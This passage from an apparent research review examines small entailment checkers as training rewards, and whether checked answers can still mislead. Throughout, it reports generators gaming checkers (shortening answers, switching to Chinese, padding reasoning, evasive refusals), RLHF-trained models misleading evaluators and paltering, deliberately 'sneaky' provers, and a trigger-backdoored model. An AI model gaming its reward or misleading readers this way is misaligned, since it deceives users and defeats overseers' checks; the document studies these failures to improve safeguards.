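None of these groups trained the same generator against several sizes of one checker, which would directly test whether smaller checkers lead to over-optimisation sooner. Ji and colleagues trained the same generator against different checkers, but the checkers differed in much more than size. The reward multiplied a score for the answer's correctness by 1 + φ, where φ is the average verdict on the answer's claims. An entailed claim counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence.

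The 8-billion-parameter checker was nearly useless because it labeled at least 97% of the claims neutral. As a result, φ was almost always zero and the generator learned nothing from it. The failure came partly from a token limit that cut the retrieved text down to a sentence or two, not from the checker's size. Raising the limit from 256 to 768 tokens increased the share of claims labeled entailed from 0% to 35.7%. A checker with respectable benchmark accuracy can fail as a reward because it gives nearly every answer the same score.

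GPT-4o-mini gave a clear signal, and the generator found one way after another to exploit it:

- The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer that the checker can contradict. A penalty for very short answers brought the length back to 216.
- The generator then stopped searching for evidence on 98% of the questions and answered from memory. A small bonus for searching fixed this, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
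- Under a later change that limited how often the generator could search and check, it began to answer in Chinese, which the checker's English prompt could not handle properly. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

The smallest checker, a version of BERT trained on medical text and then on medical NLI data, set off no such sequence. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains a better generator than a strong one, but the evidence is thin. The generator trained with the small checker scored 0.600 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity to doctors' answers, compared with 0.591 for the one trained with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran each setup only once and accept that the difference could be noise. On this measure, the small checker was also no better than one that provided no signal because it called nearly everything neutral; the generator trained with that checker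 scored 0.599.

The comparison also doesn't show that a small checker is safer. GPT-4o-mini's prompt discouraged neutral verdicts, which may have made its scores easier to exploit. With a different generator, the small checker judged 85.3% of the claims entailed, about as many as GPT-4o-mini did, but that generator still didn't go through the full sequence of shortcuts, so the strength of the signal evidently doesn't fully explain them.

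The experiment with HHEM gives better evidence that a small checker can help. In Nie and colleagues' method, FaithRL, the generator reads a passage, reasons step by step and answers a question. HHEM checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. The system cuts the reasoning off at the first unfaithful sentence and has the generator continue from the faithful part, so training can compare two attempts that differ only after that point. Each sentence also gets a reward. When the final answer is correct, faithful sentences get 1 and unfaithful ones get −1. When the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.

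The generators soon learned to pad their reasoning with sentences that were faithful but added nothing. The same trick worked against Meta's much larger checker. The researchers responded by penalizing repeated phrases and restatements of earlier points. A 32-billion-parameter judge that had not supplied the reward found far fewer unfaithful sentences after training. For one 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in reasoning that led to correct answers, and from 40.6% to 13.9% in reasoning that led to wrong ones.

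The improvement depended mainly on the restarts, not on the rewards for individual sentences. When the researchers removed the restarts and kept those rewards, the proportion of that generator's final answers that were faithful fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the 66.2% before training. So HHEM seems to have been most useful for deciding where the generator should try again. FaithRL also had the correct answers to its training questions, which limited how far the generator could drift towards text that merely satisfied HHEM. A company training a summariser seldom has an equivalent. These generators were also small, so the results do not show how well HHEM would work in training a frontier model whose errors it can hardly detect.

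Another option is to leave the checker out of training. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, had an LLM insert errors into copies of good summaries and trained generators to prefer the originals. The generator then has no checker's score to exploit, but if the altered copies also differ in style, it may just learn the style of the originals, much as NLI models learned to recognise labels from the wording of hypotheses. The researchers therefore kept the style of the copies close to that of the originals. Their measure of faithfulness rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for one with 7 billion, and ordinary training on the good summaries did just as well for the larger one.

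## Can an answer pass every check and still mislead the reader?

A checked answer can mislead its reader in two ways. The checker and the reader may both miss an unfaithful claim, or every claim may be faithful but the selection gives a wrong impression of the source. Better checkers would catch more unfaithful claims, but even a perfect entailment checker would accept a misleading selection of faithful ones.

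### A summary that leaves out the harms

> Source: "The trial enrolled 400 adults with chronic migraine. Those who took the drug had three fewer migraine days a month than those who took a placebo. Eighteen people on the drug developed liver damage, compared with one on the placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early as a result."
>
> Summary: "The trial enrolled 400 adults with chronic migraine. Those who took the drug had three fewer migraine days a month than those who took a placebo."

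Both sentences of this invented summary repeat the source word for word, so a checker should accept them. A reader would probably conclude that the trial went well. The table uses invented scores to compare this summary with two other summaries of the same source.

| What the summary reports | Scores of its claims | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment and benefit | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
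| Enrolment, benefit and liver damage | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Liver damage and early end | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

All three summaries pass easily, although a reader who saw only the benefit and a reader who saw only the liver damage would reach opposite views of the drug. The summary without the harms even scores slightly higher than the fuller one on both the mean and the minimum, so omitting the liver damage does not lower the generator's score.

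A source that supports n separate claims also supports every selection of them, so 2^n − 1 different summaries would be faithful to it. For the four sentences about the trial, that makes 15. Checking each summary as a whole wouldn't catch the misleading ones, because a source that supports two claims separately normally supports them together.

Reversing the comparison, to test whether the summary supports each statement in the source, would reveal that the summary omits the liver damage. But this test would also flag omissions in every summary shorter than its source, so someone would have to decide which statements matter.

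Arguably, entailment depends on what a typical reader would understand, and such a reader would take the summary to imply that nothing went badly wrong. If someone wrote that implication out as a claim ("The trial found no serious harms"), the source would contradict it and an ordinary checker could reject it. But most checkers score only what the answer states. What a reader infers also depends on the question, so someone who had asked only how many people took part would not be misled by the missing harms.

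With retrieval, the omitted fact may also be missing from the retrieved text. If the search returns the passage about migraine days but not the one about liver damage, the generator receives no information about the damage, and comparing the answer with the retrieved text can't reveal the omission.

### Half-truths

Political fact-checkers treat omission as a fault. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes in a prompt the rating scale used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. On this scale, a statement is "true" only if it is accurate and leaves out nothing significant. It is "half true" if it leaves out important details or takes things out of context, and "mostly false" if it contains some truth but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression". The summary of the migraine trial would be rated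 half true at best, yet the checker gives it a score of 0.98.

*Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census. The claim omits that the government will provide the gadgets, so people may think they have to buy them. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) explain in *The Missing Parts* that fact-verification systems struggle with such claims because they examine only what a claim states. The researchers built a test set of 15,000 political claims and a method, TRACER, that adds a second assessment to an existing verifier. TRACER matches the claim with the evidence, infers what the speaker wants people to conclude, and estimates how much the omitted facts matter to that conclusion. It raised the F1 score for half-true claims by up to 16 points.

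In *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, models that saw only a claim and its context could often infer how readers would interpret it and what emotions it would arouse. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when the message left something out, which is unsurprising because they lacked the evidence that would have shown what was missing. An entailment checker has the source, so it is better placed to detect omissions. But it isn't trained to look for them, and at least one published checking prompt tells the model to ignore them.

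Some kinds of training also seem to make misleading omissions more common. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call literally true statements that mislead *paltering*, as when an assistant reports a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people rate highly, made paltering more frequent and more harmful to users' decisions. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also increased it.

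These measurements are rough because people disagree about what counts as paltering or a related fault. Raters' agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM judge in the study agreed with the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases. It would therefore be hard to get consistent labels for training a small checker to detect misleading omissions, probably harder than for entailment.

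### Scoring what an answer leaves out

A summary's *coverage* is how much of the source's important content it conveys. For most documents, nobody has a complete list of what is important, so any measurement of coverage depends on someone's selection. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 races, where timing data supply the complete list. An explanation of a driver's tyre strategy, for instance, should give the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyre changes and the finishing position.

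The study scores each answer on

precision = supported claims / claims made,

coverage = relevant facts correctly stated / all relevant facts,

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

An entailment checker estimates precision. If there are eight relevant facts and an answer makes a single safe, correct claim, its precision is 1, but its coverage is 0.125 and its F1 is 0.22.

Santillana tested six models in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The Portuguese results changed most when coverage counted.

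| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok has the highest precision and the lowest F1, while Claude has the lowest precision and by far the highest F1. The five models other than Claude have similar F1 scores, so Grok's last place means less than Claude's lead. Grok was terse in Portuguese, with about four claims per answer, but it made about nine per answer in English, where its F1 of 0.858 was the highest of the six. That English result calls for some caution because a content filter on the platform blocked 71 of the English tasks for Grok and DeepSeek, so those two did not answer the same set as the others.

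To test whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them, Santillana prompted five of them to state every fact the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Feedback after each draft worked better for GPT-5.4 mini. A program listed the claims that the data contradicted and the relevant facts that the model had not yet mentioned, and the model's precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88. Santillana reports that this method also improves coverage. The program can list the missing facts only because it starts with a complete set.

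Precision and F1 also gave conflicting results for weather forecasts, another subject with a complete list of facts. In summaries of whole races, the models had the opposite problem. DeepSeek covered 42% of the relevant facts, but only 49% of its claims had support, because it included details that couldn't be confirmed from the data.

Coverage would help with the migraine trial, but not enough, because it counts every fact equally. Suppose the source contained ten relevant facts and a summary reported all of them except the liver damage. Its precision would be 1, its coverage 0.9 and its F1 0.95, the same as for a summary that left out only the number of participants. To penalise the more dangerous omission more heavily, the score would have to weight each fact by how much it would change a reader's decision. The study compared its scores with those of an LLM judge but not with human judgements,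 so it doesn't show that readers of low-coverage answers formed false beliefs.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation can be misleading even when the cited document supports the claim. Most readers take a citation to mean that the answer came from that document. But a model may produce an answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalisation*. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and influenced the model in generating it.

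Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers "Berlin" and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from that document or from its training. The output is the same in both cases, so an NLI model that compares the answer with the document can't distinguish them.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They collected the model's cited answers to real search questions. They then took a short phrase that had received a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a citation of the altered document suggests that the model was matching words.

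When Command R+ repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful goes further than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that the model added after the fact. A document about penguins that Command R+ had already classed as relevant might also be reasonable to cite. The low figure for random documents suggests that the rest of a document's content had some effect on whether the model cited it. The study covered one model and one set of questions, and the researchers regard it as a first step.

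Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. This does no harm when the model correctly answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it matters more when documents disagree. If two retrieved studies found that a treatment works and five found that it doesn't, a model already biased towards the treatment could cite only the two, and every citation would pass an entailment check. The reader would get a one-sided view of the evidence, and the citations would seem to show that the system had consulted it.

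A score averaged over an answer's existing citations can also fail to reflect a missing one. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the title and for the word "novel", both of which the user could have taken for granted, but none for the length of the coma, three months.

### Wrong answers that people accept

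People can sometimes catch unfaithful claims that a checker misses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. Their 7-billion-parameter generators are now old, but researchers still often cite the study.

In one task, a generator answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different rewards, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. In the other task, a generator wrote programs for coding problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests supplied with its problem, because a pilot study had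 shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
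|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The generators barely became more accurate. The comparison uses the same problems before and after training, so the rise can't simply be due to training having removed the easier mistakes. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the later outputs.

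The trained story model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence. Some of its quotations were invented, and an entailment checker with access to the story should reject those. But it also quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and a checker would have to accept those quotations as accurate. The coding model wrote denser programs that were harder to follow. One of them passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

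### A flawed experiment

There is good reason to doubt the results for QuALITY. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut the stories to about 480 tokens before giving them to the generator. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the shortened text. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the generator learned to give the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

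They then changed the setup for the general-preference reward. Both models received the full story, the generator reasoned before answering, and a newer Llama model replaced the old one. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the generator could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not by itself explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

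The criticism is limited too, because Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found less wrong with the coding task. The code truncated roughly a third of the problems there, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that truncating long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic because people with little time can't check a long text either.

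The dispute is mildly encouraging for entailment checkers. A checker compares the answer with the source, so a generator trained against it can earn reward by being faithful instead of just sounding plausible. This advantage shrinks when the checker's input lacks the relevant passage because of a token limit or a poor search. The coding task is a closer parallel to a small checker, since its reward came from an automatic test that caught some errors and missed others.

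### Errors that are harder to see

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, 65 volunteers had 20 seconds to judge each statement about a picture. Most people quickly notice that "clear and cloudless" is wrong for a cloudy sky, but it is much harder to tell from a photograph that a boat is not wooden. The researchers called the first kind of error obvious and the second elusive.

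They trained one version of each model only to answer correctly. For another, they made some mistakes more expensive than others. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer earned

−k(1 − a),

where a is the share of volunteers who had judged that item correctly. If only one person in five had spotted the problem, a wrong answer cost 0.8k, whereas one that everybody spotted cost nothing beyond the lost reward. Training raised k when the model was making too many mistakes on the difficult items and lowered it again when they became rarer.

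Ten people then looked for errors in descriptions written by three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, without knowing which version wrote each one. They judged 100 descriptions from each version, and every description contained an error.

| Version | Correct answers on the test set | Errors that people detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
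| Trained for accuracy alone | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| Trained with the extra penalty | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

The study had ten participants and 100 descriptions per version, so these differences could easily be larger or smaller in another group. Its reward came from known correct answers rather than an entailment checker, and its participants compared a sentence with a picture, which takes much less time than reading a report.

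The drop from 70% to 60% could have happened without the model learning to hide its errors. On the test set, training for accuracy removed 58% of the mistakes on items with obvious errors but only 36% of those on items with elusive ones, so the remaining errors were harder to spot on average. A checker has the same selection effect when it filters text.

Fewer errors can go unnoticed even when people detect a smaller share of them. If each model made errors in its descriptions as often as in its test answers, people would miss an error in about 12% of the original model's descriptions (39.3% × 0.30), 9% of those from the model trained only for accuracy and 5% of those from the model trained with the penalty. The danger is that people who see fewer mistakes may start to check less carefully.

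### Training a generator to be checkable

Training against a weak model can also make text easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the *prover*, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small model, the *verifier*, could judge. The verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

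The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the deceptive, or "sneaky", role, it should write a wrong solution that convinces the verifier. Let V′ be how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. When V′ is positive, the rewards are as follows.

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
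|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V′ | −V′ |
| Deceptive | −V′ | V′ |

Any solution that scores at or below the average earns −1 in either role. After each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on a mixture of solutions that includes the latest deceptive ones. A trick that worked in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next, so the prover has to find a new one.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example. In a word problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the deceptive prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75. To catch this error, a reader has to reread the problem.

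Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the game went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them. The game kept solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's, but improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a later paper, proposes to avoid this trade-off by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

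The deceptive solutions became harder for people to spot over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Among the verifiers that worked, larger ones were harder to fool.

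Much of the benefit seems to depend on knowing which solutions are correct. The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. This is their closest experiment to training a generator against an entailment checker. In each round, the prover eventually learned to write solutions that the verifier scored highly but that were wrong more than 80% of the time. After the verifier was retrained on those solutions, the prover generally took longer to do this again, but people did not become significantly better at judging its work. The same design flaws affect this comparison.

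The method would be harder to apply to summaries, because a person has to read the source to check a summary, whereas a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. The labels would also have to record whether a summary is misleading. If they recorded only whether each claim was faithful, the summary of the migraine trial would count as correct. The helpful prover could then be rewarded for writing it, and the verifier would never be trained to reject it.

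### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments both trained a generator against a text entailment checker and then measured whether its readers were misled. The table shows how each one differs from that design. Roit and colleagues, for example, trained a summariser against an entailment checker but did not measure whether it misled readers.

| Experiment | What earned the reward | What people judged |
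|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, stories | Arguments that a model of human preferences liked | Whether the answer was right |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Passing two simple tests | Whether the program was right |
| Pang and colleagues | Correct answers about images, with or without an extra penalty | Whether a sentence matched an image |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Correctness and a small verifier's score | Whether a mathematics solution was right |
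| Roit and colleagues | An entailment checker's score | Whether the article supported the summary |

Roit and colleagues' raters had the article in front of them, but people usually rely on a summary to avoid reading the article. Researchers could test whether training makes summaries more misleading by giving one group summaries from before training, a second group summaries from after it, and a third group the full source. All three groups would answer the same questions, such as how common serious side effects were and whether they would recommend the drug. If the second group's answers were less like the third group's than the first group's were, while the checker's scores went up, that would be direct evidence that the checker's reward had made the summaries more misleading.

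The result is hard to predict. The summariser in that earlier experiment learned to leave out details, but a summary with fewer invented details should mislead people less in other ways. The effect might also depend on the subject, since a one-sentence news summary has little room for caveats, while a summary of a trial or a contract can lose several that matter.

### Misleading text without an intention to mislead

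*Beware of deception* defines a half-truth as a statement that intentionally omits details that would change its meaning. *The Missing Parts* requires only that the claim is factually correct and misleads because important context is missing. The wider definition is more useful for generated text, since the effect on the reader is the same whether or not the omission was intentional, and nobody has to establish intent.

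Training can produce misleading text even if the generator doesn't aim to mislead and has no idea of the reader or what the reader will conclude. Suppose a generator sometimes mentions a drug's harms, and the checker gives slightly lower scores to the sentences about harms because they are long and full of conditions. Training on those scores will make those sentences rarer.

In Wen and colleagues' paper, "unintended" means that the developers did not set out to train a misleading model. In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, the researchers told the model to deceive and rewarded it for succeeding. The game shows what a model can do when trained to deceive, but it does not show that an entailment reward would lead a generator to adopt that goal.

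Liang and colleagues come closer to measuring the model's own part in this. They compare the probability p that a model privately assigns to a statement with whether it asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). Their index of indifference to the truth is

1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 when the model asserts what it considers likely, and also when it systematically asserts the opposite, as a consistent liar would. It is near 1 when the model's assertions have little to do with what it considers likely.

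In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters recommended products to shoppers. When its information showed that a product lacked a feature the shopper wanted, the model claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's private estimates changed much less than its claims, so confusion about the products alone doesn't explain the increase. An entailment checker with the product information should catch these false or unsupported claims, but it would not catch an answer that praised the product's other features and left out the missing one.

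Liang and colleagues say such a model has "effective intent", meaning the outcomes that its behaviour favours. This is weaker than a plan to deceive, and it fits a model that has learned that positive answers earn high ratings. They contrast their view with that of researchers who define the fault by the intentions of a model's designers, because those researchers don't think AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense.

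The difference affects which safeguards are likely to work. Wen and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise misleading output. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own coding model, which had learned to mislead evaluators without anyone intending it. The result comes from a single model whose training setup critics have questioned, but it is a reason not to assume that a detector built for deliberate deception will also detect when a generator has learned to leave out the liver damage.

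## What makes a small checker more reliable?

Better training can reduce the number of errors a checker misses, and careful use can limit the damage from those it still misses, but neither deals with misleading omissions.

### Training on claims that need several facts

Small checkers trail large models most on claims that combine facts, so Seo and colleagues built training data of that kind for ClearCheck. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, generated a question about something the fact mentioned, and answered it from another article. From an article on computers, for instance, it extracted the fact that computers can execute programs, generated a question about what a computer program is, and found the answer in a second article. Repeating these steps produced a list of connected facts with their supporting documents, which the model turned into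 a claim. Seo and colleagues made unsupported examples by removing some of the documents at random or changing a detail in the claim.

Compared with the checker trained only on ANLI, ClearCheck gained 5.4 points on Hover and 7.5 on CoverBench, but only 1.0 on SciFact. Over all the test examples, macro F1 rose from 81.1 to 83.8. The new data may not be the only cause, because learning to reason during training also seems to have helped. Both checkers learned to answer either with a verdict alone or with written reasoning followed by a verdict. A checker trained on the same claims as ClearCheck, but with verdicts alone, scored 80.9 overall, no better than the ANLI-only checker. ClearCheck scored 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning, so doing so for each check did not improve its overall score.

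ClearCheck is still nine points behind o1 on CoverBench, perhaps because Wikipedia prose does little to prepare a checker for financial tables. Some labels are probably wrong too, since a claim is still supported after a document is removed if the remaining documents contain the same fact. The examples also don't get harder as the checker improves.

### A generator that learns to write hard cases

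Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, adjust the difficulty of errors by training a generator to write ones that are hard for the current checker to detect. Both models start as copies of the same base model. The checker first learns from human-labelled examples. They give the generator a question and passages from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, and instruct it to write a plausible answer that the passages contradict or don't support.

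The checker judges each answer ten times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. If a is the share of attempts in which it catches the error, the generator's reward is

r = 1 − a if a > 0, and r = 0 if a = 0.

The generator receives a reward of 0.9 for an error that the checker catches once in ten attempts, and no reward for one that it catches every time. It also receives no reward for an error that the checker never catches, because the aim is to produce errors that are hard but still learnable. The drawback is that the generator isn't trained to write the errors that the checker always misses.

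The generator learned two ways to exploit the scoring. At first it wrote faithful answers. The checker accepted these most of the time, but the system counted each false alarm as a caught error, so a faithful answer that the checker rejected once in ten attempts scored 0.9. Such answers would have entered the checker's training data labeled "unfaithful".

To prevent this, the researchers rewarded an answer only if it passed at least one of two gates:

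- It does not contain the correct answer, which HotpotQA supplies. A program searches for the exact words, and the base model looks for other names for the same thing.
- It contains a named person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

The generator then switched to refusals and evasive answers, which pass the first gate because they don't contain the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when an English chemist died. The researchers wanted errors such as a wrong year, but a reply that describes him only as prominent in the mid-19th century avoids the question. They used keywords and the base model to identify refusals and evasive answers, and gave both a reward of −1.

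They tested these safeguards on 500 new questions and read ten answers from each version by hand.

| Version | Answers with a positive reward | Average reward | Unfaithful answers among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 91 | 0.288 | 9 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 277 | 0.333 | 7 |
| No gates | 500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Neither | 500 | 1.000 | 0 |

Without the gates, the generator got the highest reward for answers that were useless as training data. (The average reward of 1.000 exceeds what the formula allows with ten attempts, so those runs may have used a slightly different reward.) Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 56%, which would mean many wrong labels even with every safeguard.

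After training the generator, the researchers freeze it, keep its hard but learnable errors, and add faithful answers from the base model. They reward the checker for correct verdicts on this mix, then repeat the cycle. To see whether training the generator mattered, they compared the trained generator with a fixed one, using 4-billion-parameter checkers and the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact.

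| Checker's macro F1 | Generator that learns | Fixed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After one round | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| After two rounds | 84.4 | 73.6 |

In the first round, whether the generator learned made little difference. In the second, more training on the fixed generator's errors made the checker much worse. Its score on one set of meeting summaries fell from 84.4 to 62.6.

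The final score of 84.4 is above ClearCheck's 80.1 and about two points below FaithLens's, although both of those checkers have twice as many parameters. The widest gap with FaithLens was on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (71.4 against 84.9), perhaps because self-play used only questions and answers. On RAGTruth, a 7-billion-parameter checker that writes out its reasoning reached an F1 of 74.3 after three rounds of self-play. The same model trained on human labels alone reached 70.1, and GPT-4o reached 74.5. A version that doesn't write out its reasoning scored higher, with 78.9 before self-play and 80.5 after one round.

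Because both roles start from the same base model, the experiment doesn't test whether a small checker can learn to catch a much stronger generator's errors. The prover-verifier game involved a large capability gap, but only on mathematics problems with known answers. The gates also limit which errors the generator is trained to produce. A response that drops a hedge or reverses cause and effect may still contain the correct answer and add no new names. It would then pass neither gate and earn no reward, so the checker would get little training on such errors.

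### Verdicts with reasons

FaithLens writes out its reasoning, an explanation, and a verdict. Si and colleagues removed parts of its training one at a time to find out what each contributed. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness, and informativeness.

| Version of FaithLens | Macro F1 | Rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No reward for useful explanations | 85.7 | 84.7 |
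| No filter for useful explanations | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No filter for correct labels | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |

Rewarding useful explanations raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, far less than checking the labels did. It raised the explanations' rating by 5.7 points, so the reward mostly benefits the person reading the verdict.

Training FaithLens on the reasoning that precedes each explanation also helped more than training it on the explanations. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 82.6 when trained on both, 81.2 on reasoning alone, and 75.8 on explanations alone.

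Three people compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but more often found GPT-4o's easier to read. GPT-4.1's ratings covered only explanations of correct verdicts. A convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could make a user more likely to accept the error, and Si and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

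Running FaithLens on 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. At the price reported for the best small MiniCheck model in 2024, the same number of checks would cost about $0.02. Si and colleagues acknowledge that writing out reasons makes FaithLens slower than a model of the same size that gives only a verdict, but they don't measure the difference.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a verdict on faithfulness and list the unfaithful phrases. During reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict in the right format earned a reward of 1. A correct verdict earned between 1 and 2, depending on how closely the listed phrases matched those that people had marked. The table shows results on RAGTruth.

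| Version | F1 for verdicts | F1 for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.6 | 37.3 |
| Trained to imitate labelled examples | 66.4 | 44.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 77.4 | 44.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict and phrases | 78.1 | 50.4 |

Here too, the extra reward helped users find the error more than it improved the verdict. Imitation did badly mainly on descriptions written from structured data, a task that was not in the training set. F1 on that task fell from 85.4 before training to 65.1 after imitation, but only to 83.9 after reinforcement learning. But imitation gave the best verdicts on question answering.

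The higher F1 after reinforcement learning came entirely from fewer false alarms. The original model found 80.7% of the unfaithful answers, and the best trained version found only 71.6%. The trained version might suit someone who wants to warn readers, but as a filter it would let more unfaithful answers through. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o showed the same trade-off when it reasoned first. The share of its flags that were right rose from 53.6% to 68.3%, but the share of unfaithful answers it found fell from 90.9% to 83.1%. The trade-off is not inevitable, since DeepSeek-V3.2 improved slightly on both measures.

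To train a checker on phrases, people must also mark exactly which words are wrong, which Yu and colleagues describe as much more laborious than giving a yes-or-no label.

### Signals from inside a model

A model's internal activity can contain information that its written verdicts don't use. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such signals to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false statements in long answers. The paper tested whether claims were factual, not whether a source supported them, but its method could in principle work for faithfulness.

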